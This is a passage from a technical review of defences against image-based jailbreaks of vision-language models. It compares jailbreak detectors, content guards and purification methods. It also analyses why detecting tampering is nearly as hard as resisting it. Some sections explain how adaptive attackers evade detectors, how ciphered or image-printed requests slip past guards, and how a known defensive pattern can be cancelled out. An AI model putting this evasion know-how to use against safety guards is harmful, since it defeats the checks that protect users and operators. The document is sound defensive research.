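*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look much better for the older detectors. In one of its tests on LLaVA-1.5, VAJM succeeded 51.0% of the time with no defence, 11.2% with CIDER and 12.5% with MirrorCheck. But a detector can also lower the attack success rate by rejecting many inputs, harmless ones included. On VizWiz, a collection of low-quality photos with questions about them, the model's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 35.2% with CIDER and to 38.1% with MirrorCheck. Blurry photos are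 common on phones, so many users would notice the drop. Both teams were introducing rival detectors, so their results call for some caution, but in both sets of results CIDER performs poorly on ordinary inputs unlike those used to calibrate it.

### Requests printed inside pictures

Some attackers make an image that contains the harmful request as printed text, rather than altering an existing photo. A denoiser removes fine noise, not large printed letters. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimised perturbations. They say its effect on other attacks is uncertain and suggest text-recognition software for printed requests. If CIDER failed against such images, that would largely be because it was built for a different threat, but an operator would still have to deal with both.

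CIDER did respond to some of these images in the re-tests. In one of Yeon and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of FigStep, an attack of this type, from 84.0% to 15.6%. In Liang and colleagues' tests, CIDER's AUROC on each of the three models was highest against an attack that uses flowcharts, ranging from 0.68 to 0.94. Perhaps heavy denoising smears the printed words, which lowers the similarity between the image and the request. At a 1% false-alarm rate, though, CIDER caught only 12% to 41% of the flowcharts.

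Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tried the more direct remedy of reading the text in the image. They put harmful requests into images in six ways and replaced the accompanying text with a harmless placeholder. Guards that only process text could not see the request, so it never led them to block an image. When the answering model transcribed the images first, the guards blocked most of them. The increase in false alarms depended on the guard. For the text-only Llama Guard 3, transcription raised the block rate by 70 percentage points on harmful images and 9 on harmless ones. For another guard, WildGuard, it raised the rate by 84 and 69 points.

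Even this usually failed to stop an attacker who could choose the disguise. The team tried eleven disguises for each request, including code and ciphers, and counted a success if any of them worked. With Qwen2.5-VL as the answering model, 89% of requests succeeded with no defence, and 68% still succeeded with the strongest guard and a step that transcribed and decoded the input. Most detector papers average over attacks instead, which understated the attacker's success by about a factor of four in these tests.

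### Traces in the hidden states

Liang and colleagues built their own detector, Learning to Detect, on the answering model's hidden states. At each layer, a small linear classifier takes the hidden state at the last input token and estimates the probability that the input is unsafe:

pₗ = sigmoid(**w**ₗ · **e**ₗ + bₗ)

Here **e**ₗ is the hidden state at layer l, **w**ₗ and bₗ are learned, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The detector keeps the layers whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate in validation. The probabilities from these classifiers form a list **p**, with one entry per kept layer.

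A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress such lists and reconstruct them. It trains only on lists from safe inputs, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The suspicion score is the squared error ‖**p̂** − **p**‖², where **p̂** is the reconstruction of the list **p**. For example, with three layers, a safe input might give the list (0.05, 0.08, 0.04), which the autoencoder might reconstruct as (0.05, 0.07, 0.05), for an error of 0.0002. If an attack gave (0.40, 0.70, 0.20) and the autoencoder returned nearly the same reconstruction, the error would be about 0.54.

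The classifiers were trained on only 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, and the autoencoder on 320 safe ones, with no jailbreaks in either set. On average, the classifiers still gave attacked inputs a higher probability of being unsafe than they gave safe inputs, though a lower one than they gave plainly worded harmful requests. Liang and colleagues attribute this to attackers optimising the model's final output and leaving traces in the middle layers. The detector therefore depends on attackers not trying to hide those traces, and Liang and colleagues list adaptive attacks on the hidden states as a limitation.

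The results without such attacks are strong. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.97 to 0.98 over the six attacks on the three models, and the check took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught 80% to 99.5% of VAJM images and 22% to 90% of UMK inputs.

It caught none of the inputs from an attack called MML at that setting, although its AUROC for MML was between 0.88 and 0.96. This can happen if a few harmless inputs score higher than every attack, because the operator has to set the threshold above nearly all of the harmless inputs. Liang and colleagues give the example of a harmless request for code to reproduce a figure, which scored higher than an MML attack. The harmless inputs apparently came from a set of about 100, so one or two unusual ones could decide the result. In practice, the team suggests a looser threshold that flags about 10% of safe inputs, which would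 cause many refusals on a busy service.

Every attacked input in these tests was also a harmful request, and every unattacked one was harmless. A detector could therefore do well by recognising harm and ignoring tampering, as the layer classifiers were trained to do. The tests can't show how well a detector would spot a perturbed image in a harmless request. Testers could measure this by including such requests. The distinction may not matter to a service that only wants to stop harmful requests.

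### Comparing text, image and both

FlowGuard, the detector that Yeon and colleagues propose, needs only the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. It runs the model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and on the two together. Call the resulting probability distributions P_text, P_image and P_both. FlowGuard then computes four numbers:

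U_v = D(P_both ‖ P_text)

U_t = D(P_both ‖ P_image)

R = 1 − JSD(P_text, P_image)

S = [H(P_text) + H(P_image)] / 2 − H(P_both)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the first distribution gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the second. U_v measures how much adding the image changes the prediction, and U_t measures how much adding the user's text changes it. JSD is a symmetric measure of difference from 0 to 1, so R is high when the text alone and the image alone lead to similar predictions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

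S measures whether combining the text and the image makes the model more certain. If the text alone leaves two equally likely tokens (1 bit), the image alone leaves four (2 bits), and together they leave one (0 bits), S is 1.5. If together they leave eight (3 bits), S is −1.5. Yeon and colleagues expected that combining the text and image would reduce uncertainty for ordinary inputs, and that attacks would disrupt this reduction. When they tested the four numbers separately, S distinguished attacks from harmless inputs best, with an AUROC above 0.88 on each collection of attacks.

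An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, is used to check whether the four numbers look unusual. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that are isolated after only a few splits. The team fitted it to 10,000 harmless image-question pairs, though about 2,000 would have been enough.

They chose this method because they expected a classifier trained on known attacks to overfit to those attacks. A small neural network they trained this way did well on the attack it was trained on but failed on others. This is also a risk for detectors such as J-DAPT, which trains a classifier on fused image and text embeddings.

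FlowGuard's overall AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 was 0.942, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. It cut VAJM's success rate from 51.0% to 6.1%, compared with 11.2% for CIDER in the same test, and cut UMK's from 96.0% to 8.7%. Accuracy on the VizWiz photos dropped by only 2.4 percentage points with FlowGuard, compared with 21 with CIDER. FlowGuard also worked with GPT-4.1-mini, which provides only the probabilities of its most likely tokens, and held the average attack success rate to 10.4%.

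However, FlowGuard also reduced the success of plain harmful requests, with no attack, from 38.2% to 3.2%, so it doesn't only detect attacks. Its harmless examples were short questions about everyday photos, and a harmful request may stand out simply because it is unlike them. The small loss of accuracy on other kinds of harmless questions suggests this unlikeness is only part of the explanation.

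Yeon and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat FlowGuard. In the first, the attacker had white-box access and penalised any perturbation that moved the four numbers away from their average for harmless inputs. AUROC stayed at 0.78 or above until the penalty was so strong that the jailbreak stopped working. That is encouraging, but 0.78 is a large drop from 0.942. The penalty may have restricted the attacker more than necessary, since the attacker only has to reach some point that the isolation forest accepts, which needn't be near the average. In the second, the attacker optimised text and image towards the same opening words. This attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it.

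Neither attack tried to make the model misrecognise a picture. If a perturbation makes the vision encoder represent a handgun as a hairdryer, the image alone suggests a hairdryer, and "how do I buy this?" is consistent with that, so FlowGuard would be unlikely to flag it. Learning to Detect would probably miss it too, because hidden states computed from a hairdryer embedding may contain few signs of a weapon.

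### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, studied false alarms on "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. They set each detector's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on ordinary text prompts. At that threshold, SelfDefend, which asks another language model to judge the request, wrongly flagged 55% of the pseudo-malicious prompts. HSF, a classifier on hidden states, flagged 32%, and HiddenDetect, which uses a fixed refusal direction, flagged 6%.

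Adding such prompts to the training data as harmless examples didn't reliably solve the problem. HSF's false alarm rate fell to 27%, but its detection rate also fell, from 38% to 23%. SelfDefend's false alarm rate fell to 26%, and its detection rate stayed at 99%.

The team's own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer of the model. It ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, for instance, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 41. An ordinary prompt should keep a low average rank at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An isolation forest flags unusual sequences of these averages across layers.

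The detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous. A quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of this type, which must have helped. It also held up fairly well when attackers optimised text against it, catching 76% of attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, another language model. Under attacks designed for it, HiddenDetect caught 4% in one case and none in the other. The first detector's method extends to images because it uses the language model's layers, but these figures come from text. An attacker who can slightly adjust thousands of pixel values has more freedom than one who must swap whole tokens.

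Yeon and colleagues tested defences on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless image questions that models often refuse. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.1% with no defence, 79.5% with FlowGuard, 77.5% with MirrorCheck, 76.8% with CIDER and 74.8% with Llama Guard 4. On VizWiz, Llama Guard 4 lowered the score by only about one percentage point, while CIDER and MirrorCheck lowered it by 18 or more. Content guards seem more likely to wrongly flag alarming subject matter, while detectors that reconstruct the picture seem more likely to wrongly flag poor-quality images. An operator who ran both would have to accept both kinds of false alarm.

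### Reported results compared

The percentages below come from different tests, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Signal | Reported result | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Fall in image-text similarity after denoising | Caught 79.69% of pairs; AUROC of 0.30 to 0.72 on VAJM in a re-test | None reported |
| JailGuard | Differences between answers to altered copies | Caught 32% to 94%, depending on the model | None in the re-tests |
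| MirrorCheck | Mismatch between the picture and one redrawn from its description | AUROC of 0.35 to 0.91 on VAJM in a re-test | None in the re-tests |
| Learning to Detect | Unusual pattern of unsafe probabilities across layers | Average AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98; caught 49% to 76% on average at 1% false alarms | None; named as a limitation |
| FlowGuard | Unusual relation between predictions from text, image and both | AUROC of 0.942 with 2.4% false alarms | Two; AUROC of at least 0.78 in the first until the jailbreak failed, 11.2% attack success in the second |
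| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Changing distance from harmless reference prompts across layers | Caught 95% of text jailbreaks with 5% false alarms | Text only; caught 76% and 85% |

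## Why detecting tampering is nearly as hard as resisting it

Researchers have found it very hard to build a classifier that labels every perturbed image correctly. A detector seems to have an easier job, because it only has to notice that something is wrong with the image. The case for detectors goes like this:

1. Perturbations leave statistical traces that ordinary images don't have.
2. A program can learn to recognise those traces from examples.
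3. So a detector can catch perturbed images even when they fool the classifier.

Recognising the traces of tampering is enough to catch it only if those traces are unavoidable. If an attacker can find a perturbation that fools the classifier without leaving traces, even a perfect trace detector will miss it.

### Ten detectors re-examined

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took ten detectors from seven recent papers and tested them on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 thumbnails. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who has full access to it, and one who knows its design but not its trained weights.

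Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One detector examined the classifier's hidden layers, as several newer detectors for vision-language models do. It caught 99% of perturbations made with two simple methods. Against perturbations made with a stronger method, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

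Some of the traces came from a quirk of the digit dataset, where each digit sits inside a black frame and the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly 0. Perturbations raised those pixels slightly, which made tampered digits easy to recognise. CIFAR-10 photos have no such frame, and the difference disappeared there. Another detector measured how typical an image's hidden-layer values were for its class, on the assumption that tampered images would look unusual. On CIFAR-10, the tampered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

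Against an attacker with full access, five of the detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The hidden-layer detector raised the average L2 norm of a successful perturbation from 0.169 to 0.227, or from about 0.8 to 1 colour step per value in a CIFAR-10 thumbnail. Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. An attacker who trained a copy of one detector on separate images, and never saw the real one, still succeeded 98% of the time.

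The most successful detector ran each image through the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged the image if the predictions varied too much. JailGuard similarly alters copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them. The random detector caught 95% of CIFAR-10 perturbations from an attacker who didn't know about it. It still caught 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, but a better attempt succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations had to be about five times larger than without the detector, or roughly five steps per colour value. Carlini and Wagner call them "entirely imperceptible", though Redgrave and Czajka's results suggest that people looking for changes of this size would sometimes see them.

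These experiments show that attackers can avoid leaving the traces those ten detectors relied on. They don't rule out that a different detector would work, and the classifiers tested were much smaller than today's guards.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) made a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that anyone with a good detector for perturbations up to a certain size could use it to build a classifier that resists perturbations up to half that size, given unlimited computing time.

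The proof concerns a system that can either label an image or reject it. A content guard combined with a perturbation detector is such a system, with the outputs "safe", "harmful" and "rejected". Tramèr calls the system robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. A system that rejects everything is not robust because it rejects x itself.

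To build a classifier from this system, take an incoming image x̂, which someone may have perturbed, and do the following:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for any image x′ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If it rejects all of them, guess.

Suppose the attacker has changed the original image x by at most ε/2. Then x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts x, so the search always finds at least one image. It may find a different image from the original, but the distance d between that image and the original can't be more than ε:

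d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system gives the correct label to every image that it accepts within ε of x. The label of x′ is therefore correct.

For example, suppose the system is robust at 8/255 on a photo of a handgun, and an attacker changes the photo by up to 4/255. If the system rejects the altered photo, the search covers every image within another 4/255 of it. The search might find the original or some other noisy version, but any version the system accepts will have the label "harmful".

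If the system fails on a share β of images at distance ε, the new classifier fails on at most the same share at distance ε/2. It also makes no more mistakes on unaltered images than the system.

Tramèr compares detecting and resisting tampering to detecting and correcting errors in a transmitted message. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two digits change, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct the error only if a single digit has changed, by choosing the nearer codeword, so 010 becomes 000.

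The search makes the classifier impractical, because even a small photo has far too many versions within ε/2 to check. A program could use gradients to search more efficiently, but it might miss the accepted images.

The theorem also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that rejects an image whenever some other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and this detector accepts the result with the wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of the attacker's image gets that wrong label, including the image halfway between it and x. But the halfway image is within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier can't be wrong, so the attack can't succeed. The detector also rejects unaltered uploads that lie within ε/2 of the classifier's decision boundary.

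Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every rejection of a perturbed image as a success. This makes sense when an attacker is trying to evade the detector, but not when the attacker is trying to cause false alarms. A detector could meet the definition and still help the kind of attacker described in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* by rejecting harmless pictures that have been perturbed.

### What a reported detection rate implies

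Tramèr's theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Suppose one team reports a classifier with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any perturbation up to 4/255, and another reports 90% at 8/255 for a system that can reject images. Most researchers would doubt the first result, because the best such classifier available to Tramèr, trained without extra data, scored about 79%. The second result implies a classifier with the same 90% accuracy at 4/255, though its computing time may differ, so it warrants the same doubt even if it may sound more believable.

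Many papers report only a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), the share of tampered images that the detector misses. Tramèr converts them with a cautious bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + error rate on unaltered images)

He applied this check to 14 published detectors. The table shows his figures for five that were tested on CIFAR-10: those by Ma and Liu, Roth et al., Lee et al., Miller et al. and Raghuram et al.

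| Detector | Largest perturbation (ε) | Implied accuracy with detection at ε | Best ordinary classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | L∞ of 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2 of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

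For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Classifiers have improved since, but the 81% at 10/255 implied by Lee and colleagues' results would still be remarkable, since the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 scored 73.71% against smaller perturbations of 8/255.

The most likely explanation is that most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. A detector that catches 95% of one attack's perturbations may catch none of another's, whereas the theorem is about the worst perturbation for each image. Raghuram and colleagues did try attacks designed for their detector, but their results on handwritten digits show that those attacks were too weak. They allowed an L2 change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture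 of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8.

A plausible result, such as Roth and colleagues' 66%, can also be wrong. The check can only show which results need more scrutiny.

Certified results, meaning those backed by mathematical proof, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

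The check is harder to apply to guards. Suppose a detector catches 80% of tampered images with 5% false alarms, roughly the rates reported for CIDER, and the content guard beside it errs on 10% of unaltered images. If the 80% held for the worst perturbation within 8/255 of each image, the bound would imply a guard that is 65% accurate at 4/255 without a detector. Nobody has established how robust the best guards are at 4/255, so it's hard to say how surprising that would be. A paper that reports only AUROC doesn't give enough information to do the calculation.

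### Limits of the theorem

Tramèr's construction turns a detector into a robust classifier that needs too much computation to be practical. He accepts that detection may be easy with ordinary computers while robust classification needs enormous searches, and mathematicians have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification is hard only because of the computation. But he doubts that computing power is what limits image classifiers. Training on perturbed images can already produce a network that classifies every perturbed CIFAR-10 training image correctly but still fails on new ones, which suggests a lack of data. If so, the impractical classifier would still be an achievement, because it uses no more training data than the detector did.

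A later paper by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, considers attackers who can send any input, without a pixel budget. It proves that for any classification task a system can learn with modest resources, at least one of two things exists. The first is a single attack that fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, using inputs those defenders can't distinguish from ordinary ones. The second is a single defence that withstands every attacker with much less computing power than the defender. "Much less" means roughly the square root, so a party that can perform a trillion operations would beat opponents limited to about a million. The proof doesn't show which of the two exists for a content guard.

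For generative tasks, where many answers can be correct, Gluch and colleagues construct examples in which a defender does better by computing more after seeing the input. The examples are artificial and depend on cryptographic assumptions, but they may be relevant to guards that reason before giving a verdict. However, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra time to correct the answers.

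Secret randomness is another possible way to make detection easier. The random detector in Carlini and Wagner's study forced attackers to make larger changes because they couldn't know which parts of the network would be switched off. But attackers could still look for a perturbation that worked with most of the random settings. Tramèr says his theorem extends easily to random systems, but this only means that a robust random detector implies a robust random classifier. Whether randomness can make either one much more robust is an open question.

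A detector can also use information from outside the image. The theorem still applies if the detector uses the user's text, because the search can keep the text fixed and vary only the image. It therefore covers CIDER and FlowGuard, which compare the image with the text. Using other uploads could help, since the theorem assumes that each decision depends on one input.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that adjusts itself to a whole batch of unlabelled test images and can reject some of them. It scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier cited in the paper scored 66.6%, but ordinary classifiers can't reject images. By Tramèr's theorem, the fairer comparison is with ordinary classifiers at 4/255, the best of which scored about 79%. The system is therefore less of a breakthrough than its lead at 8/255 suggests, though it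 does run without an impossible search. A guard that has to answer each user immediately may not have a suitable batch of images to adjust to.

The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, which change one small area as much as the attacker likes. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. If one patch is in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the combined change isn't a single patch, so the step in the proof that adds two distances fails.

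### Do success and stealth trade off?

The hopeful argument would be much stronger if successful attacks had to leave traces. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Great Contradiction Showdown* that jailbreaks of vision-language models face a trade-off between success and stealth.

The first detector divides an image in two with a straight line and calculates the entropy of the pixel values on each side. Entropy is low when a region contains mostly one shade and high when it contains many shades in similar amounts. The detector tries lines at several angles and records the largest difference in entropy between the two sides. An image counts as stealthy if this difference is small.

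The theory behind the trade-off uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information. Let X be the harmful response the attacker wants, chosen from N possibilities, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the text and image that the model receives. The probability that the model produces a different response is at least

P_error ≥ (H(X) − I(X; Y₁, Y₂) − 1) / log₂ N

H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which response the attacker wants, and I is the information that the text and image give about it. With 1,024 equally likely responses, H(X) is 10 bits. If the input provides only 4 bits, the attack fails at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time. If it provides 9 bits or more, the bound is zero or below and does not rule out an attack that succeeds every time.

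This part is sound, but it only means that the attacker has to communicate what they want. Ten bits is very little information compared with the 150,528 colour values in a small photo, and the request could also be in the text. The inequality doesn't require the image to look unusual.

To connect the inequality to stealth, Kao and colleagues argue that the information I is smallest when the entropy difference between the two regions is smallest. Their proof shows only that the image's contribution to I is below an upper limit:

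√2 × √((H₁ − H₂)² + 2H₁H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two regions. Reducing an upper limit doesn't necessarily reduce the quantity below it. The limit doesn't even always fall when the difference does. If the entropies are 7 and 1 bits, the difference is 6 and the limit is 10. If both are 7 bits, the difference is 0 and the limit is 14. By this formula, the stealthier image could carry more information.

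Their experiments also give limited support for a trade-off between evading detection and jailbreaking the model. The detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on HADES, a published set of jailbreak images, but between 0.45 and 0.62 on images that the team designed to be less conspicuous. On Google's Gemini, the less conspicuous images succeeded 17% of the time and HADES 25%. On ChatGPT-4o, both succeeded about 1% of the time. On LLaVA-1.5, the less conspicuous images averaged 39%, slightly more than two other attacks, but harmful requests with no attack already succeeded 34% of the time.

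An adaptive attacker therefore isn't bound by this trade-off. The ordinary pixel perturbations in earlier sections spread faint noise over the whole image, which would probably change the entropy on both sides of a line by similar amounts. The detector also flagged 88.2% of harmless images with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) as attacks until the team added a filter, which lowered the rate to 0.4%.

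Some detectors can still make attacks harder. FlowGuard and several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined did so in tests designed to defeat them, but a better search for perturbations might make those attacks easier.

### One tampered image in 10,000

Even if attackers never adapted, most of a detector's alarms could be false, as with content guards, because tampered images are rare. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is tampered with and a detector catches 80% of those, with a 5% false alarm rate. A million uploads then give these results:

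| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary images | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 50,075 alarms, of which 80 are real. The probability that a flagged image has been tampered with is

80 / 50,075 ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16%, about one in 626. If a human reviewer spent ten seconds on each alarm, the review would take 139 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters for each tampered image found. The reviewer might not recognise it either, since the tampering is supposed to be invisible.

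Catching more attacks would barely help. If a detector caught all 100 tampered images with the same false alarm rate, only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at 80% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.008%, or one ordinary image in 12,500. Testers can't measure a rate that low with a few hundred harmless images. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software performs.

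The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed rate of one tampered upload in 10,000. If the rate were one in 100, about 14% of alarms would be real. A service under attack might see that rate for a while, but most services probably don't know their rate, because they would need a reliable detector to measure it.

An operator could run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If both detectors had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, 64 tampered images and about 2,500 ordinary ones would remain, so 2.5% of the alarms would be real. In practice, the same grainy or badly compressed photos might confuse both detectors.

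A service could also wait for several alarms before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for network security, because responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For example, a service could act only when an account triggers at least five alarms in 20 uploads. With a 5% false alarm rate and independent errors, about one honest user in 390 would reach that threshold, while someone who sent 20 tampered images would trigger 16 alarms on average. But an attacker who had prepared a perturbation on a downloaded copy of the guard might only need to upload one image.

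## Defences that remove or withstand perturbations

A service that can't tell which uploaded images someone has tampered with can clean every image before a model processes it, or use a model whose output barely changes when pixels change slightly. Neither method flags images as tampered with, so it doesn't matter that tampered images are rare. But both methods apply to ordinary images too, so any loss of accuracy can affect every user.

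### Blurring, compression and denoising

A blur can replace each colour value with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Random increases and decreases partly cancel in the average, so changes of eight steps typically shrink to about 2.7. But a perturbation that shifts whole patches of neighbouring values in the same direction passes through almost unchanged. JPEG compression also weakens fine variation more than broad changes of shade, because it stores fine variation less precisely.

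Cleaning can also erase evidence that a guard needs. A 3 × 3 blur turns a black line one pixel wide on a white background into a grey band three pixels wide with a third of the contrast. Lines that thin may spell out the name of a chemical on a bottle or a harmful request printed in the image.

Diffusion purification deliberately adds noise and then has a diffusion model remove it. The first step turns the image x into

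x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where colour values run from −1 to 1, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a sets how much of the picture remains. With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 40 colour steps. A perturbation of eight steps looks negligible beside that, but the noise alone wouldn't hide it from the weighted sum of 150,528 values described earlier. A perturbation chosen for that sum would still shift the score about 60 times as far as the noise typically does. In that simple model, the protection has to come from the denoiser, which replaces fine patterns with ones typical of its training photos. It can do the same to small lettering or a half-hidden blade.

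If an operator cleans only the guard's copy of an image, the answering model still receives the details that cleaning removed. Meta advises giving both models the image at the same resolution, and the same reasoning applies to cleaning.

*UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared several cleaning methods on LLaVA-1.5. The paper's own method, UniGuard, adds a learned pattern to the image and a short text to the prompt. The attacks paired images designed to make the model write toxic text with prompts that also invite it. An attack succeeded if an automated scorer rated the output above 0.5 on any of five attributes, such as threats or profanity. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 1,000 ordinary questions about images.

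| Defence | Attack success, unlimited pixel changes | Attack success, changes up to 64/255 | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 73.7% | 82.0% |
| 3 × 3 blur | 39.0% | 31.5% | 80.1% |
| Heavy compression | 37.7% | 34.1% | 78.1% |
| Diffusion purification | 40.4% | 30.3% | 41.2% |
| UniGuard, learned text | 25.2% | 20.0% | 81.8% |
| UniGuard, handwritten text | 25.7% | 21.5% | 77.2% |

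Diffusion purification halved the model's accuracy and protected it about as well as a blur that takes almost no computation. The amount of added noise matters a lot, so adding less might have preserved more accuracy. Hossain and Imteaj tried two noise levels on a larger LLaVA model. With perturbations of up to 128/255, purification cut the average rate of toxic attributes in the output from 30.4% to about 15%. At 16/255, it cut the rate only from 20.8% to 18.8% or 17.4%, depending on the noise level, so it helped less against the subtler attack. Neither team reports attacks designed to survive purification.

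These tests concern jailbreaks of an answering model. Cleaning helped much less in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which tested a guard. Even smoothing prevented only about one in five induced false alarms.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added random noise, without removing it afterwards, to counter perturbations that made LLaVA describe pictures wrongly. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the visual features of a perturbed picture had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the original. Adding noise raised the similarity to 0.71, and LLaVA's captions became about as good as those of models with robust encoders.

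The weighted-sum model doesn't predict this recovery, because in that model random noise barely changes the effect of a chosen perturbation. Malik and colleagues suggest that perturbations push the features into unstable positions, and they did find that noise moved the features of perturbed images further than those of clean ones. The improvement survived a partly adaptive attack that averaged over many noisy copies, but it didn't hold against fully adaptive attackers with white-box access. The team therefore recommends noise only when the attacker doesn't know how the service processes images.

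### UniGuard's learned pattern

UniGuard adds the same pattern v to every image. To find it, Oh and colleagues took one jailbreak image x and 574 harmful sentences c₁, c₂, … and looked for the pattern within a budget ε that minimises

log P(c₁ | x + v) + log P(c₂ | x + v) + …

where P is the probability that LLaVA writes the sentence. They also add text to the user's prompt, which is either a learned string of tokens or the sentence "DO NOT include harmful content in your response". Although they call this a guardrail, it isn't a guard in the sense used here, because it gives no verdict.

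UniGuard has the lowest attack success rates in the table, but much of its lead comes from combining an image pattern with learned text. The image pattern alone, with a budget of 64/255, left a success rate of 38.8%, almost the same as the blur, and the text alone left 56.2%. A fairer comparison would also have added the text to the blurred images. The 64/255 pattern damages ordinary pictures more than a 32/255 pattern does, and the team considers 32/255 a better balance, though at that budget the pattern alone left a success rate of 53.7%.

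The defence transferred to other models. On MiniGPT-4, a pattern and text computed on LLaVA reduced attack success from 37.2% to about 25%.

Oh and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the pattern or the added text, so they didn't test adaptive attacks. The defence depends heavily on this secrecy, because adding a fixed pattern to every image only shifts the set of images that the model can receive. An attacker who knew the pattern could compensate for it exactly, except where pixel values are trimmed at black or white, and the image part of the defence would then do nothing.

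### Robust encoders that need no labels

A robust encoder gives an image nearly the same embedding after any small perturbation. TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photos with the correct class names. This works for those classes but can distort the embeddings of everything else. TeCoA also scores embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. This causes problems for models such as LLaVA, which use the lengths.

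Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid both problems with a method called FARE. For each image x, the loss is

L(x) = maximum over x′ of ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

where E₀ is the original CLIP encoder, E is the copy in training, and x′ ranges over all images within the budget of x. The training program searches for the perturbed image whose new embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, then adjusts E to bring it closer. In the three-number example, the handgun photo had the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a perturbation moved it to (2, 0, 1). The loss for that pair would be 0² + 1² + 1² = 2, and training would pull the perturbed image back towards (2, 1, 2).

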